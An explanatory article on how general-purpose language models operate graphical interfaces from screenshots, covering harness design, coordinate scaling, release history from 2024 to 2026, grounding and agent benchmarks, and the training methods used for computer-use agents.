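# Native computer use in general-purpose language models and how it is evaluated

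## What native computer use is and how it developed

AI developers use "computer use" to mean that a language model operates ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. The model receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions, which another program carries out. It can attempt to use any application that a person can operate with a mouse and keyboard, without anyone having to build a special connection to that application.

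Native computer use is a narrower term, meaning that a developer has trained this ability into a general-purpose model, the same one that answers questions and writes code, instead of supplying it through a separate specialised model or added components. Anthropic released an early example in October 2024. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Google had also built it into their general models.

### An expense form, step by step

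Suppose an employee wants to claim back an £18 taxi fare. Her company's expense system is a web page with boxes for the date and amount, a drop-down menu of categories and a Submit button. She types one sentence asking for Tuesday's taxi fare to be entered under travel.

From here two pieces of software share the work. The model is the trained neural network. It takes in text and images and puts out text, and on its own it cannot move a cursor by one pixel. The harness is the program around the model: it takes the screenshots, carries out the actions, keeps the history and sets limits, such as a maximum number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the company's guide for developers, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. On the pattern in that guide, the exchange runs like this:

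1. The harness sends the model the employee's sentence, along with a notice that a computer tool is available. The model's first reply is often just a request for a screenshot.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture.
3. The model returns an action in a fixed format, in this case a left click at a point so many pixels across and so many down, which falls inside the amount box.
4. The harness turns that into a real mouse click, captures the screen again and sends the new picture, in which the amount box now has a blinking cursor.
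5. The model returns the next action, typing "18", and the cycle repeats through the date, the menu and the Submit button. When a reply contains no further action, the harness stops and shows the employee whatever text the reply does contain.

The built-in tool in OpenAI's guide has nine kinds of action: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, and take a screenshot. None of them is specific to forms or the web, so they also work in a spreadsheet or a photo editor. A model can include several actions in one reply, such as clicking a box, typing a figure, and pressing Tab. The harness then runs them in order and takes a single screenshot at the end.

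*Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version that differs only in detail. The harness sends a list of recent actions with each screenshot, and after each action it also sends the current page's URL. The model can respond with a request for the user to confirm an action, such as a purchase, before the harness carries it out. An error, a safety stop or the user can end the loop early.

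The model receives nothing between screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published when the company first released computer use, likens this to a flipbook and warns that the model can miss short-lived events. If the expense page shows "Amount must include pence" for only a second, the message may appear and disappear between screenshots, and the next one will show a form that has failed to submit for no visible reason.

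A step is one round of observing and acting, even when it holds several batched actions. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its screenshots, reasoning and actions. The model and harness together make a computer-use agent. Grounding is finding the exact place on the screen that matches an intended target, such as the amount box in the example, and it matters a good deal for what "native" means.

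The record of the attempt also has to fit in the model's context window, the most input it can take in at once. The window is measured in tokens, which may be short words, pieces of longer words or patches of an image. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that works from past screenshots and actions as well as current ones, so a long task takes up more and more of the window. Window sizes vary widely. Google set an input limit of 128,000 tokens for its specialised Gemini 2.5 model, while OpenAI advertised up to a million tokens of context for GPT-5.4.

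A model can also work from a text description of the expense page instead of a screenshot. The browser holds a structured description called the document object model, or DOM, which records that the page has a text box labelled "Amount" and a button labelled "Submit". Operating systems keep a similar description of the controls in desktop applications, called the accessibility tree, mainly so that screen-reading software can announce them to blind users. If the harness passes on such a description, the model can identify a control by name instead of by its position on the screen. OpenAI offers a browser tool that works this way. In its sample program, the model receives the text of a visitor-badge page with a short list of labelled controls, and replies that "Mira" should go in the name field.

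If the expense system also accepts typed commands, the agent can use that text interface, called a command line, instead of the page. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it, and the output goes back to the model. OpenAI describes this loop for its own command-running tool. A coding agent is a model that works mainly this way, by reading and writing files and running commands.

In the strict sense, computer use means operating a computer only through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, but developers use the term more loosely. OpenAI's guide also counts having the model write short scripts to control a browser, and the company trained GPT-5.4 for both methods.

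### What "native" means

Imagine a model that can read the screenshot of the expense page perfectly well, and can explain that the fare belongs in the amount box, but cannot give the position of that box in the picture. Until late 2024 this was a common state of affairs. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, picked out coordinates as the most important new feature of that release, because earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not reliably give the point to click. (Google's Gemini, he noted, could already return boxes around objects in an image.)

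Developers have dealt with this gap in three ways, and the expense form shows the difference between them.

The oldest design leaves the general-purpose model unchanged and adds a separate component for grounding, which means locating things on the screen. The component might draw a numbered frame around every control it detects. The model then outputs a choice such as "frame 7", and the harness clicks at that frame's location. If the component fails to frame a drop-down menu, the model has no number to choose for it, even if it has interpreted the form correctly.

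In the second design, a developer takes a capable model and trains a specialised version of it to operate screens. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, or CUA, combined the vision of an existing model, GPT-4o, with reasoning that the company developed through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Google DeepMind likewise built its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One network now both interprets the form and chooses where to click, but it is a separate product with its own limits. Google DeepMind optimised its model mainly for web browsers and said it was not yet ready to control a desktop operating system. An employer who wanted the expense agent to fill in the form and then write a program to reconcile the month's claims might well have needed a second model to write the program.

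The third design, called native, trains the general-purpose model itself to use a computer. The same network reads the receipt, chooses the category, places the click and, if necessary, writes the reconciliation program. Its computer use therefore depends on the same image processing as its other visual tasks. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.4's computer use partly to better general visual perception. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Changelog* that a bug in image encoding had degraded image understanding in two newly released models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and that fixing it improved their results on visual tasks, including computer use.

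"Native" is a developer's term, and no agreed test separates native models from others. OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its "first general-purpose model with native computer-use capabilities". In the same announcement, it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model without the label, scored within one percentage point of GPT-5.4 on a desktop benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex could fall outside the claim because it is a coding model, but GPT-5.2, a general model that also lacked the label, still completed nearly half of the same tasks. The label does reflect OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5.4 for computer use and ship a tool for it with the model.

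Google has used "native" in two senses. In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a specialised model that could "natively fill out forms", which can only mean working through the interface as a person does. Eight months later, Quiros (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, used the word to describe how Google packages the feature. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* announced that Google had "integrated natively" what used to be a standalone model. Quiros said little about the training, except that some of it targets prompt injection, the planting of text that tries to make a model follow someone other than the user. He wrote that computer use had previously existed only as the separate Gemini 2.5 model. But The Decoder's news report on the release, *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, lists computer-use scores for two earlier general models,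 Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Evidently a model can do some of this work before its maker sells it as a feature. Anthropic did not use the word for its October 2024 release, although that release fits the definition as well as any later one.

A model with native computer use still needs a harness. Anthropic said at the start that Claude could use a computer "when run through the appropriate software setup". Willison told his readers, "You provide the computer". To try the feature, he ran a ready-made Linux desktop from Anthropic, in which an ordinary utility program followed the model's instructions to move the pointer and press the buttons. The harness also has to keep positions in the screenshot matched to positions on the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns users of Claude 4.6 models that oversized screenshots are shrunk before they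 reach the model, which can make the click coordinates wrong.

Since 29 September 2026, OpenAI has offered to run the browser for customers as part of a service for building agents. The loop still needs a harness, but much of it now runs on OpenAI's machines. The customer's application still handles sign-in and approves access to websites.

### Releases from October 2024 to late 2026

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta in an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its main general-purpose model at the time. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes it as the first frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, to offer computer use in public beta, and gives filling in a form with data from the user's computer as an example. It also calls the feature experimental and error-prone.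 The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. On another occasion, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with CUA and with Operator, a product in which CUA worked a web browser for the user. It offered Operator first to Pro subscribers in the United States. CUA's results were uneven in the few informal trials that OpenAI published with the launch. It entered a shopping list into a to-do application in ten out of ten attempts, but found a suitable house on a property site in only three out of ten. Developers got access to the specialised model on 11 March 2025, under the name computer-use-preview.

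Google DeepMind released a preview of its specialised Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model on 7 October 2025. By then, two of the three companies had chosen the specialised design, and only Anthropic had started from a general model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 with computer use among its built-in tools. OpenAI called it its first general-purpose model with native computer use, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had offered the ability more than sixteen months earlier. GPT-5.4 mini, released on 17 March, also had it, but the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did not. GPT-5.5, released in April, kept it. Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash on 24 June and extended it from browsers and phones to desktop computers.

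OpenAI then retired its specialised model, computer-use-preview. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on 22 April 2026 and shut the model down on 23 July. It named GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced general-purpose model, as the substitute. OpenAI's specialised design had lasted about eighteen months from the launch of Operator.

In later releases, computer use has been one ability among several. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, it listed computer use beside reasoning, coding and research. On 26 October it advertised "precise computer use" in GPT-6.1 Terra. By late November, two newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared in the sample programs in OpenAI's guide.

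In the same edition of the guide, OpenAI advises developers using GPT-6 Astra to have the model write code that operates the interface, because one script can combine many actions with loops and conditions. This advice departs from the trend towards human-style control, though the tool that returns individual clicks and keystrokes remains available.

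## How a screenshot becomes a mouse click

Whether a model writes a script or requests single clicks, it usually has to specify a point on the screen using only a screenshot. The harness then moves the pointer there. Clicks go wrong when the model picks the wrong point, the harness converts the coordinates incorrectly, or the screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

### One step, message by message

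In the expense form example, every box is now full and only the Submit button is left to click. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a reference page for developers, describes what the harness and the model send each other. Besides the instruction, the history and the latest screenshot, the harness sends a one-line declaration of the computer tools. Anthropic's service expands that line into about 4,500 tokens of tool definitions and standing instructions.

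The model replies with a block of structured data, often after a sentence about what it is going to do. The block contains an identifier, the name of an action, and the action's details. To click the Submit button, it might specify a left click at [900, 510], meaning 900 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 510 from the top.

On a desktop, the harness might click with PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the pointer and presses keys. In a browser, it might use Playwright, which lets a program control web pages. The harness then sends the model a result that includes the tool call's identifier.

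Anthropic requires the harness to return a screenshot only when Claude requests one. After a click, the text "OK" is enough, so Claude typically requests a screenshot at the end of a group of actions. OpenAI expects the harness to return a new screenshot after each set of actions. It also warns that a call marked "completed" is one the model has finished writing, and that the application still has to execute it.

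An "OK" means only that the harness made a click. The harness returns the same "OK" if the click lands on blank space beside the button. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step.

### Actions and batches

Anthropic's current toolset has 17 actions, against nine in OpenAI's. Much of the difference comes from how each company divides up the mouse.

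| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the screen | screenshot, zoom | screenshot |
| Click | left, right, middle, double and triple click | click (with a choice of button), double-click |
| Move and drag | move, drag, press left button, release left button, report pointer position | move, drag |
| Scroll | scroll | scroll |
| Use the keyboard | type text, press key, hold key | type text, press key |
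| Pause | wait | wait |

Both companies let a model hold modifier keys during a mouse action, such as Shift while clicking to extend a selection. Anthropic offers separate mouse press and release actions for drags that need more than a start and end point, and recommends these actions for selecting cells in a spreadsheet.

Claude uses zoom, which has no counterpart in OpenAI's list, to read small text such as tab titles and line numbers. The model gives the corners of a rectangle, and the harness captures that part of the display at full resolution and sends it as a new picture. Any later click still uses the coordinates of the full screenshot. A model that writes Python for OpenAI's sample desktop harness should be able to do something similar, because the harness will display any image the script produces, including a cropped screenshot.

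Batching several actions into one reply reduces the number of exchanges between model and harness. OpenAI's retired preview model returned one action per call, while its current tool returns an ordered list of actions. Developers using Anthropic's toolset can switch batching off if their harness cannot handle it.

The drawback is that the model chooses the second action before seeing what the first one did. Typed text goes into whichever box is active, so if the click misses the amount box, the "18" ends up in another box or nowhere. Anthropic therefore tells developers to run a batch in order and stop at the first failure. The harness reports the failed action as an error and answers each later one with a fixed message saying it did not run.

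Failure here means that the harness could not carry out the action, for example because the point was outside the display. A click on the wrong control raises no error, so the rest of the batch still runs.

A batch can also include an action that a person should approve first. One reply could fill in the last box of the expense form and click Submit. If an application needs human approval for such actions, Anthropic advises that it check before each one, since one check per reply may come too early or too late.

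### From the picture back to the screen

A coordinate only makes sense relative to a particular image. Suppose the employee's monitor is 2560 by 1440 pixels, and the Submit button measures 160 by 48 pixels, centred at (1800, 1020). The harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720, which Anthropic recommends as a safe default. In the smaller image, the button measures 80 by 24 pixels and is centred at (900, 510). The model locates it exactly and returns those coordinates.

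The harness must now undo the shrinking:

- screen x = 900 × (2560 ÷ 1280) = 1800
- screen y = 510 × (1440 ÷ 720) = 1020

If it skips this step, it clicks at (900, 510) on the real screen, which is 900 pixels to the left of the button and 510 above it. The form stays unsubmitted even though the model made no mistake, and the stray click may have opened something else.

The error grows with the target's distance from the top left corner of the screen. A control at (20, 20) in the small picture belongs at (40, 40) on the screen, so the uncorrected click misses by only 20 pixels horizontally and vertically and may still hit a large button. Near the bottom right corner, the miss approaches half the width and height of the screen. This can make the bug confusing to watch, because an agent might open menus in the top left but never manage to press a Submit button in the bottom right.

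Macs can produce the opposite error, because their screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system. A harness that ignores this sends the pointer twice as far from the top left corner as it should.

The scale need not be a round number. Anthropic's sample code computes the largest screenshot size that satisfies one limit on the longest side and another on total pixels. With limits of 1,568 pixels and 1.15 million pixels, the total is the stricter limit for this monitor. The scale is therefore the square root of 1,150,000 ÷ 3,686,400, or about 0.5585, and the screenshot becomes 1429 by 804. The harness divides each returned coordinate by 0.5585 before clicking.

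*Bel* (2026), a paper on improving visual agents without training, reuses an existing test script for ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding benchmark. The script shrinks the 81 largest of the benchmark's 1,581 screenshots but compares the model's coordinates in the shrunken image with the target's coordinates in the original. This mismatch lowers measured accuracy on the largest screenshots for a reason unrelated to the models. *Bel* reports the flaw but keeps the script unchanged.

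Anthropic's troubleshooting advice distinguishes scaling errors from grounding failures. If clicks are consistently offset in one direction, the harness is probably failing to convert the coordinates. If they land in the right area but miss, the target may be very small, or shrinking the screenshot may have removed too much detail. If the model clicks the wrong control, the instruction may be ambiguous or the page may contain lookalikes, and a description such as "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right" can help. Anthropic also found that clicks were more accurate when the harness put the written instruction before the screenshot, so that the model already had the target in its input when it processed the image.

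Some failures that look like misplaced clicks happen because the screenshot is incomplete. The operating system draws certain drop-down menus, so a screenshot of the browser's page area does not include them. If the expense form's category menu is one of these, the model can open it, but the menu will be missing from the next screenshot. The model would then have to use the keyboard or some other method.

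### How much detail reaches the model

Harnesses shrink screenshots because models accept images only up to a certain size and larger images use more tokens. The limits below come from Anthropic's May 2026 guidance and OpenAI's March announcement of GPT-5.4.

| Model or setting | Longest side (pixels) | Total pixels | Does 2560 × 1440 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family | 1,568 | 1.15 million | No |
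| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,576 | 3.75 million | Yes |
| OpenAI, "high" detail | 2,048 | 2.56 million | No |
| OpenAI, "original" detail | 6,000 | 10.24 million | Yes |

Anthropic's earlier tool silently shrank oversized screenshots, but the toolset the company documented in September 2026 rejects them with an error. This is less convenient but makes the problem much easier to diagnose. Requests with more than 20 images have a stricter size limit, and Anthropic advises keeping both sides of each image to 2,000 pixels. If the harness keeps every screenshot, a 2560-pixel one accepted at the start of a task can therefore cause trouble a few dozen exchanges later.

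The extra detail can make a large difference to a model's score. OpenAI originally reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 64.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it raised the older model's score by 9.3 percentage points to 74.0%, explaining in a footnote that a new setting preserved the original image resolution. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, so the revision cut its lead over GPT-5.3-Codex from about ten points to one.

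I would put a good deal of weight on this as evidence that the harness and its settings belong to any score.

The footnote is weaker evidence about clicking in particular, because OpenAI gave no breakdown by task. Sharper pictures help a model read small text as well as aim, and it is unclear how much each effect contributed.

Shrinking a screenshot can make clicks less accurate because small targets lose pixels. In Anthropic's example, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 screen shrinks to about five pixels at 1280 by 720. Anthropic reports a "meaningful quality lift" for Opus 4.7 from increasing the resolution to 1920 by 1080, but gives no figures. OpenAI recommends the "original" setting for computer use and advises against "high", although its March announcement credited both with better click accuracy. For developers who need to save tokens, OpenAI reports strong performance at 1440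 by 900 and 1600 by 900.

### Testing the aim alone

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding on dense professional screens. It contains 1,581 items from 23 applications across five industries and three operating systems, according to the summary in *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Each item pairs a screenshot with an instruction that identifies one target. The model returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box around the target. The largest screenshots measure 6016 by 3384 pixels, about twice the total pixel count that OpenAI's "original" setting allows.

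The highest recent score is 93.17%, which *GroundingPI* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra. *GroundAnything* (2026) gives the same figure, so the two papers may well be reporting one measurement. Small open models score far lower. *BiGrounder* (November 2026) reports 65.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and 66.6% for its own 4-billion-parameter model.

Icons remain harder to locate than text. In office software, GPT-6 Astra found 98.87% of text targets and 96.23% of icons. The gap was wider in computer-aided design (CAD), at 95.43% and 85.94%, and in software development tools, at 96.10% and 84.83%. A text label often repeats a word from the instruction, whereas the model has to know what an icon stands for.

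A second, closer look at the screen improves accuracy a great deal, at least for weaker models. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that selects parts of the screen for the model to inspect more closely before it answers. With the open model Qwen3-VL, the method raised accuracy on CAD icons from 14.1% to 40.6%, and on office icons from 35.8% to 67.9%. *MHVF* (2026) lists a published result of 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the screenshot in stages. However, Anthropic found no consistent benefit from cutting screenshots into tiles, perhaps because fixed tiles can separate a control from the surroundings that identify it.

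These scores do not reliably rank the models, because the papers use different prompts and amounts of cropping. The gap between 87.9% and 93.17% reflects differences in both the models and the methods used with them.

The strongest models are also nearing the maximum score on ScreenSpot-Pro, but finer tests still show differences between them. In *PointerBench* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5 led the reported models with an average of 83.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 77.7%. All three scored above 97% on spreadsheets, but on text tasks they scored 69.6%, 63.2% and 53.4%, respectively.

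A target's position on the screen also affects how accurately a model locates it, so two identical buttons can differ in difficulty. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) maps a model's accuracy across a 40 by 40 grid and marks the weakest areas as blind zones. It then applies the map for Qwen3-VL-8B to ScreenSpot-Pro, where accuracy was lower inside the blind zones for every element type, platform and application group reported.

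A grounding score leaves out most of what an agent does. The instruction already specifies the target, so the model does not have to work out that the taxi fare belongs under travel, or notice that the form requires a different currency. The score also does not show whether the model would check the result. Even within one family, a model can click more precisely than another but reason less well. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner.

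The score also measures single clicks, so even with a figure in the nineties, errors can add up over a long task. If an agent hit 93.17% of its targets and its misses were independent, it would land twenty clicks in a row only about 24% of the time. Real agents may do better because they can look at the next screenshot and try again, and many everyday buttons are larger than the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro.

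### When the button has moved

Every ScreenSpot-Pro target is stationary, but *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes a moving target. Task 052 asks the agent to go to the booking page for Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, on a simulated travel site and select the Deluxe Suite. The agent first has to close a promotional pop-up that drifts continuously around the screen and covers part of the search results.

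In the published example, the first screenshot shows the pop-up in the upper right. The agent works out the position of its Close button and sends a click. By the time the click arrives, the pop-up has moved, and the next screenshot shows it in the lower left. The agent tries again, and the pop-up appears in the middle right. The agent writes that "the popup keeps reappearing", although it never closed.

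The grounding was correct for the screenshot, but the screen had changed before the model clicked, so the click was stale. More careful reasoning cannot fix this, because it lengthens the delay between the screenshot and the click. Batching actions can lengthen it further. The benchmark's harness paused for three seconds after each action, so the third action in a batch came at least six seconds after the first, even though its target was chosen from a screenshot taken before the first.

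*OSWORLD 2.0* describes the gap as inherent to agents that work from separate screenshots, and argues for agents that watch the screen continuously. In the meantime, a harness can prevent some wrong clicks. One of OpenAI's sample programs checks that a proposed click falls inside the permitted control, then checks again immediately before clicking in case the page has changed. If the control has moved, the program raises an error instead of clicking. A script could also look up the button's current position and click it at once, but it would then rely on the page's underlying structure as well as the screenshot.

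Drifting pop-ups are rare, and only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve a continuously changing display. Slow pages often cause a milder version of the problem. If a banner loads after the screenshot and pushes the expense form down, a click aimed at Submit may land on the box above it. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click to give the page time to respond.

### What a screenshot cannot show

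A moving pop-up's position is visible, but other controls hide something until the agent uses them. In October, *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced LatentGUIWorld, a benchmark built around this difficulty. It has six short tasks in three pairs, with 150 test episodes per task.

The Drag pair shows the idea best. In the ordinary version, the agent drags a shape into its matching outline, and the shape follows the pointer pixel for pixel. In the altered version, the point of control stays in the centre of the screen while the view moves, rather as in a first-person video game, and the shape travels by some hidden multiple of each movement. The researchers call this multiple the gain, and it changes from one episode to the next:

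distance the shape moves = gain × distance the agent commands

Suppose the agent commands a movement of 100 pixels and the shape moves 50. The gain is 0.5, so the agent must command 400 pixels to cover the remaining 200. It can't determine the gain from a single screenshot and has to compare the movement it commanded with the distance the shape moved.

In Ten-Choice, ten identical-looking items each reveal a message when the pointer reaches them, and the agent must find and click the one with a given message. The altered version adds a hidden gain to the movement of the view. In Rotation, the agent turns part of an image until it lines up with the rest. Both versions of Rotation have a hidden gain, which can be negative, making the part turn the opposite way.

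Lu and colleagues sort the tasks by the evidence they require. At level I₀, the screen and general knowledge are enough. At I₁, a trial action directly reveals the missing fact. At I₂, the agent must relate its own action to the resulting change. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | Drag, ordinary (I₀) | Drag, altered (I₂) | Ten-Choice, ordinary (I₁) | Ten-Choice, altered (I₂) | Rotation, inner ring (I₂) | Rotation, outer ring (I₂) |
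|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 4.7 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 18.0 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 6.0 |
| LatentLearner-9B (the researchers' model) | 96.0 | 41.3 | 99.3 | 40.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The four general models never failed the ordinary versions of Drag and Ten-Choice, but they almost always failed the altered version of Drag, which had the same goal. This was partly because of how they grouped their actions. A single drag command presses, moves and releases before the model receives another screenshot, so in Rotation the model has no chance to correct the result. Intermediate screenshots did not always help. In some attempts, GPT-6 Astra aligned the image correctly but then kept moving and lost the alignment.

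The models also failed to explore unprompted. When Lu and colleagues added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions, telling it that the view was egocentric and that it should explore first, its successes rose from 28 to 41 out of 50 in the altered Ten-Choice and from 1 to 11 in the altered Drag. The model therefore had some ability that it wasn't using, but even with a strong hint it failed nearly four in five Drag episodes.

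The comparison with LatentLearner-9B needs care because the researchers trained it on 24,000 demonstrations of these same six kinds of task, whereas the general models had no task-specific training. The general models also used different interfaces, with GPT-6 Astra writing code and Claude Opus 5 using Anthropic's computer tools, so the table compares combinations of model and interface.

Comparing versions of the small model is more informative. Its overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 19.6% when whole clicks and drags replaced its separate move, press and release actions, with the demonstrations converted to match. Further training with reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the altered Drag task from 41.3% to 92.0%. Rotation remained difficult, with success rates of 27.3% on the inner ring and 11.3% on the outer.

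An agent could process expense claims for years without encountering a hidden gain, because expense forms don't have one. The closest everyday cases are probably maps, three-dimensional models and image editors, where the same mouse movement can have different effects depending on the zoom level or the selected tool.

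## How models are trained to operate software

Lu and colleagues trained their small model first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Developers of full computer-use agents tend to teach grounding first, then follow the same two steps. Commercial developers publish little about this work, so most public detail comes from research systems such as ByteDance's UI-TARS and UI-TARS-2, OpenCUA and ComputerRL.

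### Teaching a model where things are

A grounding example pairs a screenshot and a description of one element with that element's location. Developers can produce such examples automatically, because the browser or operating system records where it drew each element. For *UI-TARS* (2025), researchers collected screenshots with the type, text and bounding box of each element, and trained the model to return the centre of the box as fractions of the screen's width and height.

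The centre of the expense form's Submit button is at (1800, 1020) on the employee's 2560 by 1440 screen, so the correct answer for the description "the blue Submit button" is (0.703, 0.708), given as fractions of the screen's width and height. Training adjusts the network to make that answer more likely.

The public datasets used to train UI-TARS gave locations for about 14.8 million elements on web pages, 2.5 million on phones and 1.1 million on desktops. Recordings of whole tasks were much scarcer, at about 6,400 for the web, 145,000 for phones and none for desktops. ByteDance added its own data but did not disclose the totals.

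UI-TARS also learned to compare consecutive screenshots, describe what had changed, and judge whether a click or keypress had occurred. An agent needs this skill to notice when a click meant for the Submit button landed on blank space.

Results from early grounding models show how much this training mattered. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark related to ScreenSpot-Pro but easier, OpenAI's general model GPT-4o found 18.3% of targets. Two early models trained for screens, CogAgent and SeeClick, found 47.4% and 53.4%, and UI-TARS-7B reached 89.5%. CogAgent and SeeClick are now mainly of historical interest, since they scored 7.7% and 1.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GPT-6 Astra now exceeds 90%.

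Accurate grounding, or locating the right item on the screen, is not enough to make a model a good agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, compared a general open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a smaller model that they had trained for computer use. On a grounding test, the general model scored 87.0% and the smaller one 88.5%. On OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, the general model completed 3.9% and the smaller one 23.0%. OSWorld's creators later corrected the set and reissued it as OSWorld-Verified.

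### Learning from demonstrations

The second stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model receives an instruction, the history and the current screenshot, and learns to predict what a person did next. Because recordings of people using software were scarce, ByteDance first trained UI-TARS on about six million illustrated software tutorials from the web.

Wang and colleagues built a recorder that runs in the background on people's own computers and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees. They released 22,625 recorded tasks from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each.

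A raw recording contains thousands of tiny events, so software merges them into clicks, drags and typed strings, then pairs each action with a screenshot from before it happened. A screenshot from just before a click would show the pointer already on the button, revealing where to click, so the software uses one from before the pointer started moving.

A model trained to imitate only the actions in about 27,000 human demonstrations completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The recordings didn't include people's reasoning, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning for each step and flag mistakes. In a controlled comparison, reasoning that reflected on earlier steps raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%.

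OpenCUA-72B, the largest OpenCUA model, completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, up from 5.0% for the general model it was built on. Its training used no reinforcement learning. The training data combined human demonstrations with grounding examples, general text and images, and 8,000 attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, so the gain did not come from the demonstrations alone.

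To train UI-TARS-2, ByteDance had annotators speak their thoughts aloud as they worked. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) says that a pilot that added explanations to finished recordings failed because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked through unfamiliar ones, so the data included searching and trial and error. OpenCUA's results suggest that reasoning written afterwards can still help, even if it differs from what the person thought.

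Flawless demonstrations also never show a model how to recover from a mistake. For UI-TARS, annotators found errors in the model's own attempts and supplied both the correct action and a sensible next step after the error. If the model had closed a page instead of bookmarking it, for example, the next step was to reopen the page.

ByteDance then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of actions to make the corrected one more likely relative to the mistake. For UI-TARS-2, annotators intervened earlier, watching the model work and accepting or replacing each action it proposed.

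### Trial, error and reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Each task needs a starting point, an instruction and a way to judge the result. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes OSWorld tasks this way. A snapshot restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to a known state, and a script inspects the machine's final state and returns a reward. For the expense form, the script might check the company's database for an £18 taxi claim dated Tuesday.

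To train UI-TARS-2, ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines and computed rewards differently depending on the task. In browser games, a script read the score or level. For search questions, a language model compared the agent's answer with a known one. General tasks on 690 websites had no answer key, so UI-TARS-2 scored its own attempts using the text history and the last five screenshots.

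The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second network, the value model, estimates how well an attempt will go, and an action's "advantage" measures how much better things went than expected. PPO then compares the model before and after an update:

ratio = new probability of the output ÷ old probability of the output

Training pushes this ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. PPO clips the ratio so that one lucky attempt cannot change the model too much. ByteDance raised the upper limit, which made it easier for rare but useful actions to become common.

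The table shows the gains that the developers report for each kind of training. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Training added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | Demonstrations, grounding and general data | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | Preference training on corrected errors | OSWorld, 15 steps | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| UI-TARS-72B | Preference training on corrected errors | OSWorld, 15 steps | 18.8 | 22.7 |
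| UI-TARS-2 | Reinforcement learning | OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Reinforcement learning | AndroidWorld (phones) | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Reinforcement learning | Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7 | 88.2 |

Imitation appears to contribute far more than reinforcement learning, but the table probably understates reinforcement learning's effect. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 in cycles and used successful attempts from one cycle as demonstrations for the next, so the 43.0% starting point already includes gains from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning.

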